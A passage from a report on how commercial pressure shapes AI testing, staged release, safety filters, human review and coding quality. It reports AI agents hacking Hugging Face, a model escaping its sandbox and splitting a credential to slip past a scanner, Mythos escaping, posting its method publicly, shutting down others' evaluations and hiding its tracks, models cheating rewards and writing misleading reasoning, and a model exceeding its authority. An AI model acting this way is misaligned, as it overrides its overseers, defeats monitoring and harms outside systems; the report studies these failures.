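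METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught it to hide its misbehaviour. METR believes testers cannot distinguish good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

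Some failures happen because people misjudge a warning. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen an agent use the same board and other agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these details from OpenAI's report, which adds that the agents got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

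Ending the test on 27 June might have prevented this, but a longer test would not have, since the agents did the damage during the test. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, because stopping a test delays whatever depends on its results, but the sequence of events does not show that it did.

Other disputes are about which precautions a developer's own rules require. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with a "high" level of hacking ability. The safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model. Fortune (2026) reports that experts raised similar doubts in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Longer testing would not have settled the dispute, because both sides had the same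 result and disagreed about which safeguards it required.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The incident happened long before the final version, which supports this argument, although Apollo stands to benefit because it was moving into that kind of work itself.

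OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

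## Releasing early and fixing later

Some developers release a product before they have finished looking for faults, because they expect real use to reveal things that no test would. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It can be a sound way to find faults or an excuse for haste, depending on how many people get the product at first and whether the company can withdraw it.

### The case for early release

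In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects a series of gradually more useful AI systems, so it thinks developers can best make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and that early release gives the public time to adapt while the models are still comparatively weak. If AI instead became powerful in one sudden jump, developers could only rehearse for that moment, and they would treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to deserve. OpenAI says it previously took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it held back at first for fear of misuse.

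OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models. Two years later, it reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most, and that its existing tests had limitations it had not known about. A company preparing in private for those two years would have put some of its effort into guarding against the wrong dangers.

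Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for several years, disputes the company's account of its history. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports his reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the cautious release was already iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment can be very slow, and a company cannot use the principle to justify any particular launch date.

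The best evidence for learning from use comes from a model OpenAI had not released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it did things the existing tests had not caught. In one case, its instructions were to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's own rules were to post them on GitHub, a public website for code. Earlier models had given up in this situation, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, got out and posted the results on GitHub.

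In another task, a scanner detected a login credential in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, which kept the whole credential hidden from the scanner. Controls that check one action at a time can approve every step of a plan like this.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, as of 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

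This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing a product early to the public. OpenAI learned what it needed from a limited group under close monitoring, with no paying customers. Even this limited use led to a leak. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The post contained only a better way to train a small model, so nobody was harmed.

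### When to stop testing

Software engineers have a standard formula for the best time to stop testing and release. Okumoto and Goel published it in 1980, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. In this formula, a program starts with *a* faults and testers find each remaining fault at a rate of *b* a day, so *ae*^(−*bT*) faults remain after *T* days. Each fault costs *c*₁ to deal with before release and *c*₂ afterwards, and each day of delay costs *c*₃. Originally *c*₃ covered only testing, but it can also include lost sales.

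One more day of testing finds about *abe*^(−*bT*) faults and saves *c*₂ − *c*₁ on each. Testing is worth its cost until that daily saving falls to *c*₃, which happens at

*T* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃).

As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 faults and *b* is 0.05, so testers find about 5% of the remaining faults each day. A fault costs $10,000 to repair before release and $200,000 after it, counting the harm to users. On the first day, testing saves about 5 × $190,000 = $950,000. If delay costs $50,000 a day, the company should test until the daily saving falls to that amount, which takes 59 days and leaves five faults. If delay costs $500,000 a day, it should stop after 13 days, with 53 faults left.

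A company that pays only part of the cost of a fault will stop sooner:

| Cost of delay per day | Share of *c*₂ that the company pays | Days of testing | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | All | 59 | 5 |
| $50,000 | Half | 44 | 11 |
| $500,000 | All | 13 | 53 |
| $500,000 | Half | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, the company releases 15 days sooner than in the first, which saves it about $220,000 but causes about $585,000 more in harm to other people. In the last row, even the first day of testing costs the company more than it saves, so it does best to release the program untested.

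Delay may cost a leading AI developer far more. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic lost about $9 million in sales for each day it delayed a new model. With the same 100 faults and discovery rate, a day of testing would pay for itself only if the average fault cost at least $1.8 million more after release than before.

In *Bicriterion release policy for exponential software reliability growth model*, Kapur, Agarwala and Garg (1994) show how a company can weigh reliability as well as cost when deciding when to release software. In their example, a company that considers only cost tests for 47 days, and its program then has a 74% chance of running for two days without a failure. If the company spends its whole budget on testing instead, it can test for 220 days and raise that chance to 90%. The total cost rises by only a quarter, because the company fixes more faults before release, when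 repairs are cheaper. They recommend prioritising reliability for nuclear reactors, space shuttles and heart monitors.

Both versions of the formula assume that faults are independent and that every repair works perfectly. Neither assumption holds for AI models, since training a model to correct one fault can create another. The company also has to estimate *a* and *b* while it is still testing.

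Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the test record of a real program with 397 known faults, recalculating the best release time at regular intervals, as a project manager would have to. Releasing the first time the formula recommended it would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best moment, which came more than twice as far into testing. Waiting another 20 intervals would have cut the excess to about 5%. The study covered a single program and used invented costs, but it gives a reason not to release at the formula's first recommendation.

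For AI, the formula's most important gap is that it doesn't account for faults that testers may be unable to find before release. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults appear only in real use. If delay costs $50,000 a day, the company should now stop testing after 54 days because testers have fewer faults to find. Another year of testing would uncover none of those 20. This is OpenAI's argument in mathematical form, but the company must still decide how many users to expose to the 20 faults while it looks for them.

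### Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

In a staged release, the company first chooses a small group of users and decides which results would make it stop the release. It also names someone who can order a stop and keeps the previous version ready to run. It then gives the new version to the small group and compares their results with everyone else's. If nothing goes wrong, it widens the group and repeats the comparison.

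If something goes wrong, the company can limit the damage immediately by changing the product's instructions, adding a filter, restoring the previous version or switching the product off. Engineers then repair the fault, add a test for it and release the repaired version to a small group first. Even a repair that looks simple can introduce new faults, so this limited release is still needed, although it is tempting to skip.

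Releasing a product to a small trial group first makes each fault cheaper. In the example, suppose $10,000 of the $200,000 is the cost of the repair and the other $190,000 is harm that grows in proportion to the number of users. If only 1% of users have the product, the same fault costs about $11,900. The company still loses sales from everyone who is waiting, so a trial reduces the harm from faults much more than it reduces the cost of delay.

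A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week. In a trial with 1% of users, it would harm ten people a week. If one victim in 50 reports the harm, the company can expect 0.2 reports a week, with an 82% chance of getting none in any given week. After the full launch, the fault would harm 1,000 people a week and produce about 20 reports. The company would have to run the trial for about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of getting at least one report.

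A report of a fault during a trial release would have to stand out from ordinary complaints. If 1% of users complain in a normal week, a trial with 100,000 users produces about 1,000 complaints a week, and that number varies by 30 or so through chance alone. Some faults produce no complaints, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which users in the trial seemed to enjoy.

Companies can find more harm by looking for it than by waiting for reports. If a monitoring program scanned the trial conversations and detected half of the harmful ones, the chance of missing all ten victims in a week would be about one in 1,000. For such monitoring, the company has to keep and examine what people write. Anthropic now requires all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this has "real costs for us with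 customers".

### How Anthropic released Mythos

Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in stages, starting with its own staff. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that Anthropic, for the first time, ran a 24-hour check before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel and found no sign of the model consistently pursuing its own aims. Anthropic made the model available to staff on 24 February.

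Monitoring then picked up a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, the model was told to escape from a secure computer and contact a researcher, who learned it had succeeded from an unexpected email. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Another time, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations.

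The 24-hour check had missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic explains that the short deadline encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures, and that a small group could not use the model in as many ways as the whole company later did. Some of the behaviour was also so rare that a one-day check was unlikely to find it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering its tracks in fewer than one in a million coding sessions.

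Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model only to about 50 partners that maintain important software. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, but the company wanted defenders to use the model's abilities before attackers had them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

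Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group of outsiders gained access to the model in April, although Anthropic had intended to restrict access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information in earlier leaks. They had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the partners' new version, but added separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that requests were passed to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers in an external bug bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute had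 made progress towards one.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that, less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, the company wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. A week later, it judged its own to be strong enough. They may have been almost finished on 2 June, but commercial pressure could also have influenced the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how much. Anthropic was open about wanting a quick launch and accepted broader filters to get one, so at least one consequence of the speed was a less useful product.

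Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. It objected that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

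The episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. It also shows the downside for deployers, who lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks without warning, although they could still use Anthropic's other models.

Governments can impose a staged release too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the United States also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The most open access to Mythos itself is still limited to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as the same model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards.

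Anthropic held back its strongest model from the public for nine weeks, which is evidence that competition doesn't always force a developer to launch at once. But in June it thought other companies would need six to 12 months to build similar models. Waiting uses up a smaller share of a lead that long, and Anthropic might have chosen differently if a rival had been two weeks behind.

### How Waymo expanded

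Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has expanded in stages for years. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By November 2026 it was operating in 13 US areas but had allowed its cars onto freeways in only five (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

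Waymo's safety results on city streets are impressive. The company compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and found 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%. This implies that its cars had about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry's road safety institute (IIHS), reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

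Even with an average this good, the cars could still have a serious weakness in one kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts cautioned that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. The figures are therefore little evidence of how the cars handle freeway roadworks.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026 because of problems in construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company was updating its software and expected to resume soon. After it resumed, the problem returned. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.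 *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one had also tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

Waymo then temporarily stopped freeway rides in every market but kept driving on city streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that the company would continue testing with trained specialists.

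Staging the release helped by letting Waymo close one part of its service while keeping the rest open. Fixing the fault after release worked less well, because the first repair failed and California, not Waymo, decided to stop.

Waymo can also measure its failures more easily than companies that sell chatbots can. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, so Waymo can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never realise it was wrong or report it to the developer.

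### Where fixing later fails

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because customers used it through the company's own service and its cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot stop people from keeping the faulty one, and users with some skill can remove the safeguards through further training. OpenAI accepts this limit to its own principle and thinks that a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify a model before sharing its weights. A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious problems appeared. Competition from cheap open-weight models would make that delay expensive.

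Open-weight models also limit how much other companies gain by holding back their own models. Anthropic warned in June that other companies might release models like Mythos without safeguards against misuse. If they do, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos will have given defenders some extra time to repair their software but won't have prevented the danger.

Some harm is irreversible even if the company withdraws the product at once. A company can account for this in the formula by raising *c*₂, but this lengthens the best testing time surprisingly little. If delay costs $50,000 a day, raising the cost of a fault after release from $200,000 to $2 million increases the best testing time from 59 days to 106. The formula also uses average costs, so it gives a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 million disaster the same weight as a certain loss of $200,000. Most people would not weigh them equally,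 especially if the disaster included deaths.

Harms that develop slowly may not appear until a staged release is over. If a company starts with 1% of its users and doubles the group every week, everyone has the product after seven weeks. If the product is a chatbot that makes some people dependent on it, and the damage takes three months to show, the company will see the first cases more than a month after the last user has received it. The company could withhold the new version from a comparison group for a year, but its rivals would probably release several models in that time.

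### Models that stay inside the company

A model can be as dangerous before it reaches the public as afterward, although every stage of a release so far has relied on it being less dangerous beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

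For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. By autumn, many employees no longer believed that this was possible.

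Two results of training worried the sources most. Developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now sometimes show little of it or write a misleading version that satisfies the people checking. If this is common, both testing and monitoring will become less reliable just as the consequences of a mistake grow.

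The people Mills spoke to disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve the problems. Others want the companies to keep their best models for internal use, perhaps selling products built with them for science, mathematics and business. A third group wants the training of new models to stop.

Keeping a model internal stops criminals from using it unless they break in or get access through a contractor they know, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving while its developer uses it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

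Internal use also lacks many of the benefits of iterative deployment. Fewer people use the model, so rare faults take longer to appear, and outsiders cannot report them. The public does not get time to adapt. If companies' private models keep pulling ahead of their public ones, the next release could be a large jump in ability, which OpenAI's gradual approach was supposed to avoid.

Withholding a model from release does not end the commercial pressure. A developer can still gain on its rivals by using the unreleased model to write code and speed up research. It might even use the model more freely, since most release rules apply only when a model is about to reach customers.

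Mills's report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, because many sources described it and neither company denied it in the replies she quotes. It is weaker evidence of how many employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety, because the sources are anonymous, worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and Mills gives no figure for the staff as a whole. The fear is also a prediction about decisions the companies have not yet made.

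## Keeping AI products safe, affordable and fast in daily use

A company pays for most pre-release testing once, but a safeguard that runs while customers use the product adds a little to the cost of every request. It may need extra computing power or staff time, slow down answers, or block harmless questions. A company that competes on price and speed has a reason to trim such safeguards, especially those with the largest drawbacks.

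### What a filter costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one filter read each request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two filters added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. At that rate, a product with 10 million conversations a day would have about 38,000 extra refusals daily.

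Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic brought the cost down. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter first, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
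| A probe first, then the better filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Much of the saving came from using the expensive filter only on suspicious conversations. Suppose that filter costs 1 unit per conversation. In the third design, a filter costing a third as much checked every conversation and passed about 10% to the expensive one, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The fourth design replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model already calculated while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of conversations, so the average cost fell to 0.055, about an eighth of the third design's.

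Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to computing. The design that used the least computing was also the hardest to get around in the company's tests, so Anthropic did not save money by accepting weaker protection.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older filters had a rate of only 0.073%. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

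Anthropic was measuring its own product, but it ran the final design on a month of real traffic, which is good evidence of how much the filters disrupt ordinary use. Filters for other subjects may block more legitimate requests, because few ordinary customers ask about nerve agents, while many programmers do work that resembles hacking. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Fable 5.

Filters can also make customers wait. If a filter could check only complete answers, a customer whose answer took ten seconds to write would look at an empty screen for those ten seconds. Anthropic's filters instead check the answer in batches as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. Making answers repeatable can also slow a product, as it did in the Thinking Machines trial.

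Over longer periods, developers can improve speed and reliability together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation in which the model scored 72.6% on a set of computer tasks and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Why a highly ranked model can be unreliable

A filter for dangerous requests does not prevent wrong answers to ordinary ones. The results of a test called AA-Omniscience suggest that deployers cannot avoid those errors just by choosing a model near the top of the rankings.

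The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, argues that ordinary scoring encourages developers to build models that attempt every question, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. AA-Omniscience takes marks off for wrong answers. It also measures a guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate: out of the questions a model doesn't get right, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

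GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although it ranked second overall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% to 50% for other leading models in October. The rate doesn't show how many of all the questions a model got wrong, but other published scores make it possible to work this out for three models:

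| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 for Argon.

Which model is best depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose an unanswered question costs a business $5, because an employee has to deal with it, and a wrong answer costs $50. Per 100 questions, unanswered questions and wrong answers would cost the business $350 with Argon, $435 with Carbon and $935 with Opus 5.5. If a wrong answer also cost only $5, Opus 5.5 would be the cheapest at $170, followed by Carbon at $210 and Argon at $260.

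The overall ranking hardly reflects this difference. Avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of the main index in Artificial Analysis (2026), so the gap between 4% and 59% makes a difference of less than three points out of 100.

These questions are hard, and the models answer them from memory. A customer-service agent normally looks up the company's own documents, so its error rate should be lower than these figures. The tendency to guess probably matters most when the documents don't contain the answer.

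### Building a customer-service agent

Suppose an airline wants an agent that can answer passengers' questions, change bookings and pay refunds. The staff first decide what counts as an error and estimate what each kind costs. Quoting the wrong baggage allowance may cost the airline one bag fee, while showing a passenger someone else's booking could bring a fine. They should also count refusing a valid refund as an error, because otherwise an agent that turns everyone down would appear to make no errors.

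Next they build a test set from real requests, and experienced staff agree on the right outcome for each. The set should include rare and awkward cases, and some where the right response is "I don't know". They hide part of the set from the people who write the agent's instructions, who might otherwise tune the agent to those questions.

Even a fairly large test set gives only a rough estimate of an agent's error rate. If the agent makes five errors in 500 test requests, its measured error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. At 100,000 requests a month, that range means about 300 to 2,300 errors.

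The airline also has to check the automatic grader that marks the answers. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated a banking-agent test whose grader had misjudged some attempts in which the agent ran into a problem and recovered. It also replaced three of its grading models with a newer one that agreed well with human judgement. Most scores on its main index moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. The airline could do a similar check by having employees mark 100 answers and comparing their marks with the automatic ones.

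The staff then limit what the agent can do. They might let it see only the logged-in passenger's bookings and pay refunds of up to $100. The booking system should enforce these limits, because a model may ignore a written instruction. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A limit in the booking system protects the airline whichever model it uses.

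For anything above those limits, the agent prepares the action and an employee approves it. Agents still need this help with complicated work. In September 2026, the best score on a business workflow test devised by the software company Zapier was 69% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Before the agent answers passengers directly, the airline can have it draft replies while employees continue to write the ones passengers receive. Comparing the two reveals the agent's errors without exposing passengers to them, much as Anthropic ran its new filters on live traffic without letting them block anything. The airline can then move to a staged release.

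### When human review pays for itself

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests a month and makes a mistake in 1% of them. At $50 each, the 1,000 mistakes cost $50,000. If employees review 20,000 of the requests at $1 each and catch 700 mistakes, the airline spends $20,000 to save $35,000, a net saving of $15,000.

The result depends on choosing the right requests to review. In a random 20,000, employees would find at most about 200 mistakes, which would save $10,000 at the same review cost of $20,000. They need to catch at least 400 to break even. Also reviewing the 80,000 requests that were not chosen would cost more than it saved, because they contain only 300 mistakes and each $1 review would save 19 cents on average.

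The airline can pick out risky requests with simple rules, such as flagging large refunds or unusual tickets, or by asking the agent how sure it is. Asking works only if the agent is right more often when it says it is sure. If the agent guesses when it doesn't know, its mistakes look like its correct answers, and employees are less likely to see them.

Human review is expensive compared with computing. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a typical request uses 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, 100,000 requests a month cost $2,800. A filter that added 23.7% to that would cost about $660 a month, and one that added 1% would cost $28. Better engineering has made automatic filters cheap, but it has lowered the cost of human review much less. At a wage of $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1, and 20,000 of them a month take about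 670 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs.

A company could easily drop this worthwhile review because its customers bear part of the cost of mistakes. If passengers bear half of the $50 cost of each mistake, the airline saves only $17,500 by catching 700 of them. Review then loses the airline $2,500 a month, even though it saves the airline and its passengers $15,000 overall. If a better model halved the error rate, the same effort would catch about 350 mistakes instead of 700, and the airline would be right to review fewer requests, as long as it chose them well.

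### When the supplier changes the model

A new model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' main index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about computer code, because it left out key facts more often. Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon, but it also gave wrong answers to 5% of all questions, up from Argon's 2%. An airline that chose Argon for its caution would need to know about this increase before upgrading.

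Changes also don't always continue in the same direction. OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. On a revised test, the rate was 50% for that model in October and 59% for its successor in November.

The airline should therefore keep using a fixed version of the model where its supplier allows it, and run the full test set on any replacement before switching. A small difference in errors, such as five in 500 requests for the old model and nine for the new one, could easily be chance, so employees should read the failures to see whether the new model makes a more serious kind of mistake. They also need to retest the limits and the rules for choosing which requests to review, because a new model may fail on different requests.

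A deployer doesn't have to adopt every new model. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but at the volumes above, switching would save the airline only $700 a month, probably less than a thorough retest would cost. If the supplier retires the old model, however, the airline has to switch and must finish testing by the supplier's deadline. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid such deadlines, but it has to maintain the model and its safeguards itself.

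### Businesses that changed course

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna compared this with the work of 700 full-time employees and expected the chatbot to add $40 million to profits that year, the Chinese business outlet 字母榜 reported in *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026).

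At the same rate of use, a gain of $40 million a year is about $1.50 per conversation. If each mistake cost $50, three extra mistakes in every 100 conversations would cancel it. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company … wants you back* that Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs.

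Ford had a similar experience with quality control. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools had not worked as well as expected. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford executive who said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to get a high-quality product. The same week, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a well-known study of new-car quality. Ford still uses AI, and credits the improvement to both AI and its engineers' expertise.

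It is harder to tell how common such reversals are. The largest figures come from a February 2026 Careerminds survey of 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs over the previous year. According to 字母榜, 54.6% said that AI had needed more human supervision than expected, and only 8.4% said their AI-driven reorganisation had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again. About 68% of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI had already refilled at least a quarter of those jobs.

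Other surveys give lower numbers. Illingworth cites 32% for American managers who had rehired for a role they cut because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies had rehired workers or regretted replacing them.

Careerminds sells services to companies that are laying people off, so it benefits from attention to the subject. Its survey also left out businesses that introduced AI without dismissing anyone, and those businesses may have kept enough staff to catch the AI's mistakes. These surveys are reasonable evidence that managers often underestimate how much supervision AI needs, but poor evidence of how often AI products fail, because a company may also rehire when business picks up or when too many remaining employees leave.

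### Whether AI-assisted coding brings more faults

Companies also use AI to write the software around their products, partly to release it sooner. DORA, a research group at Google, studies the effects in an annual survey of people who work in software. The survey measures throughput, or how fast and efficiently teams deliver changes, and instability, which concerns the quality and reliability of what they release.

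In the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and more instability, meaning that releases tended to cause more problems. RedMonk (2025) reports that in 2025 greater use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. By then, 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

According to Google Cloud (2025), this happens because AI lets programmers produce more changes, and teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback let more faults through. If this is right, a company that uses AI to release sooner has to spend some of the time it gains on checking.

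Google's *2025 state of AI assisted software development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It sorts respondents into seven groups. The two groups with above-average throughput and low instability make up nearly 40% of respondents. Another 15% are stable but slow, and 10% do badly on both measures.

This shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but a slow team might still cause more faults if it sped up. The teams that do well on both may have better tests, simpler products or more experienced programmers. The survey relies on what people say about their own work. It also cannot show that AI caused the instability, since teams with troubled software may have turned to AI for help. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for Google, which sells AI coding tools.

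Newer data suggest that testing has begun to catch up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs in August 2026. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells software for such runs. Success rates on teams' main versions of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and programmers were fixing broken versions sooner. Yet most teams were delivering no faster, because they were starting far more work than they could review and combine.

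CircleCI recorded what its customers' systems did, which is better evidence than opinion. But a change can pass every automated test and still fail in use, so CircleCI's data do not contradict DORA's finding about instability.

A survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, also suggests that checking AI's work takes up much of the time that AI saves. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell From 68% to 26%* (2026). Engineering managers reported spending more time managing and correcting AI's work than programmers did.

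The benefits can also take time to appear. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a May 2026 DORA report that describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months before output rises. A company that has promised investors quick savings may be tempted to make up for that dip by cutting back on review while its staff are still learning which AI mistakes to look for.

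## What deadlines and rivalry did to quality in other fields

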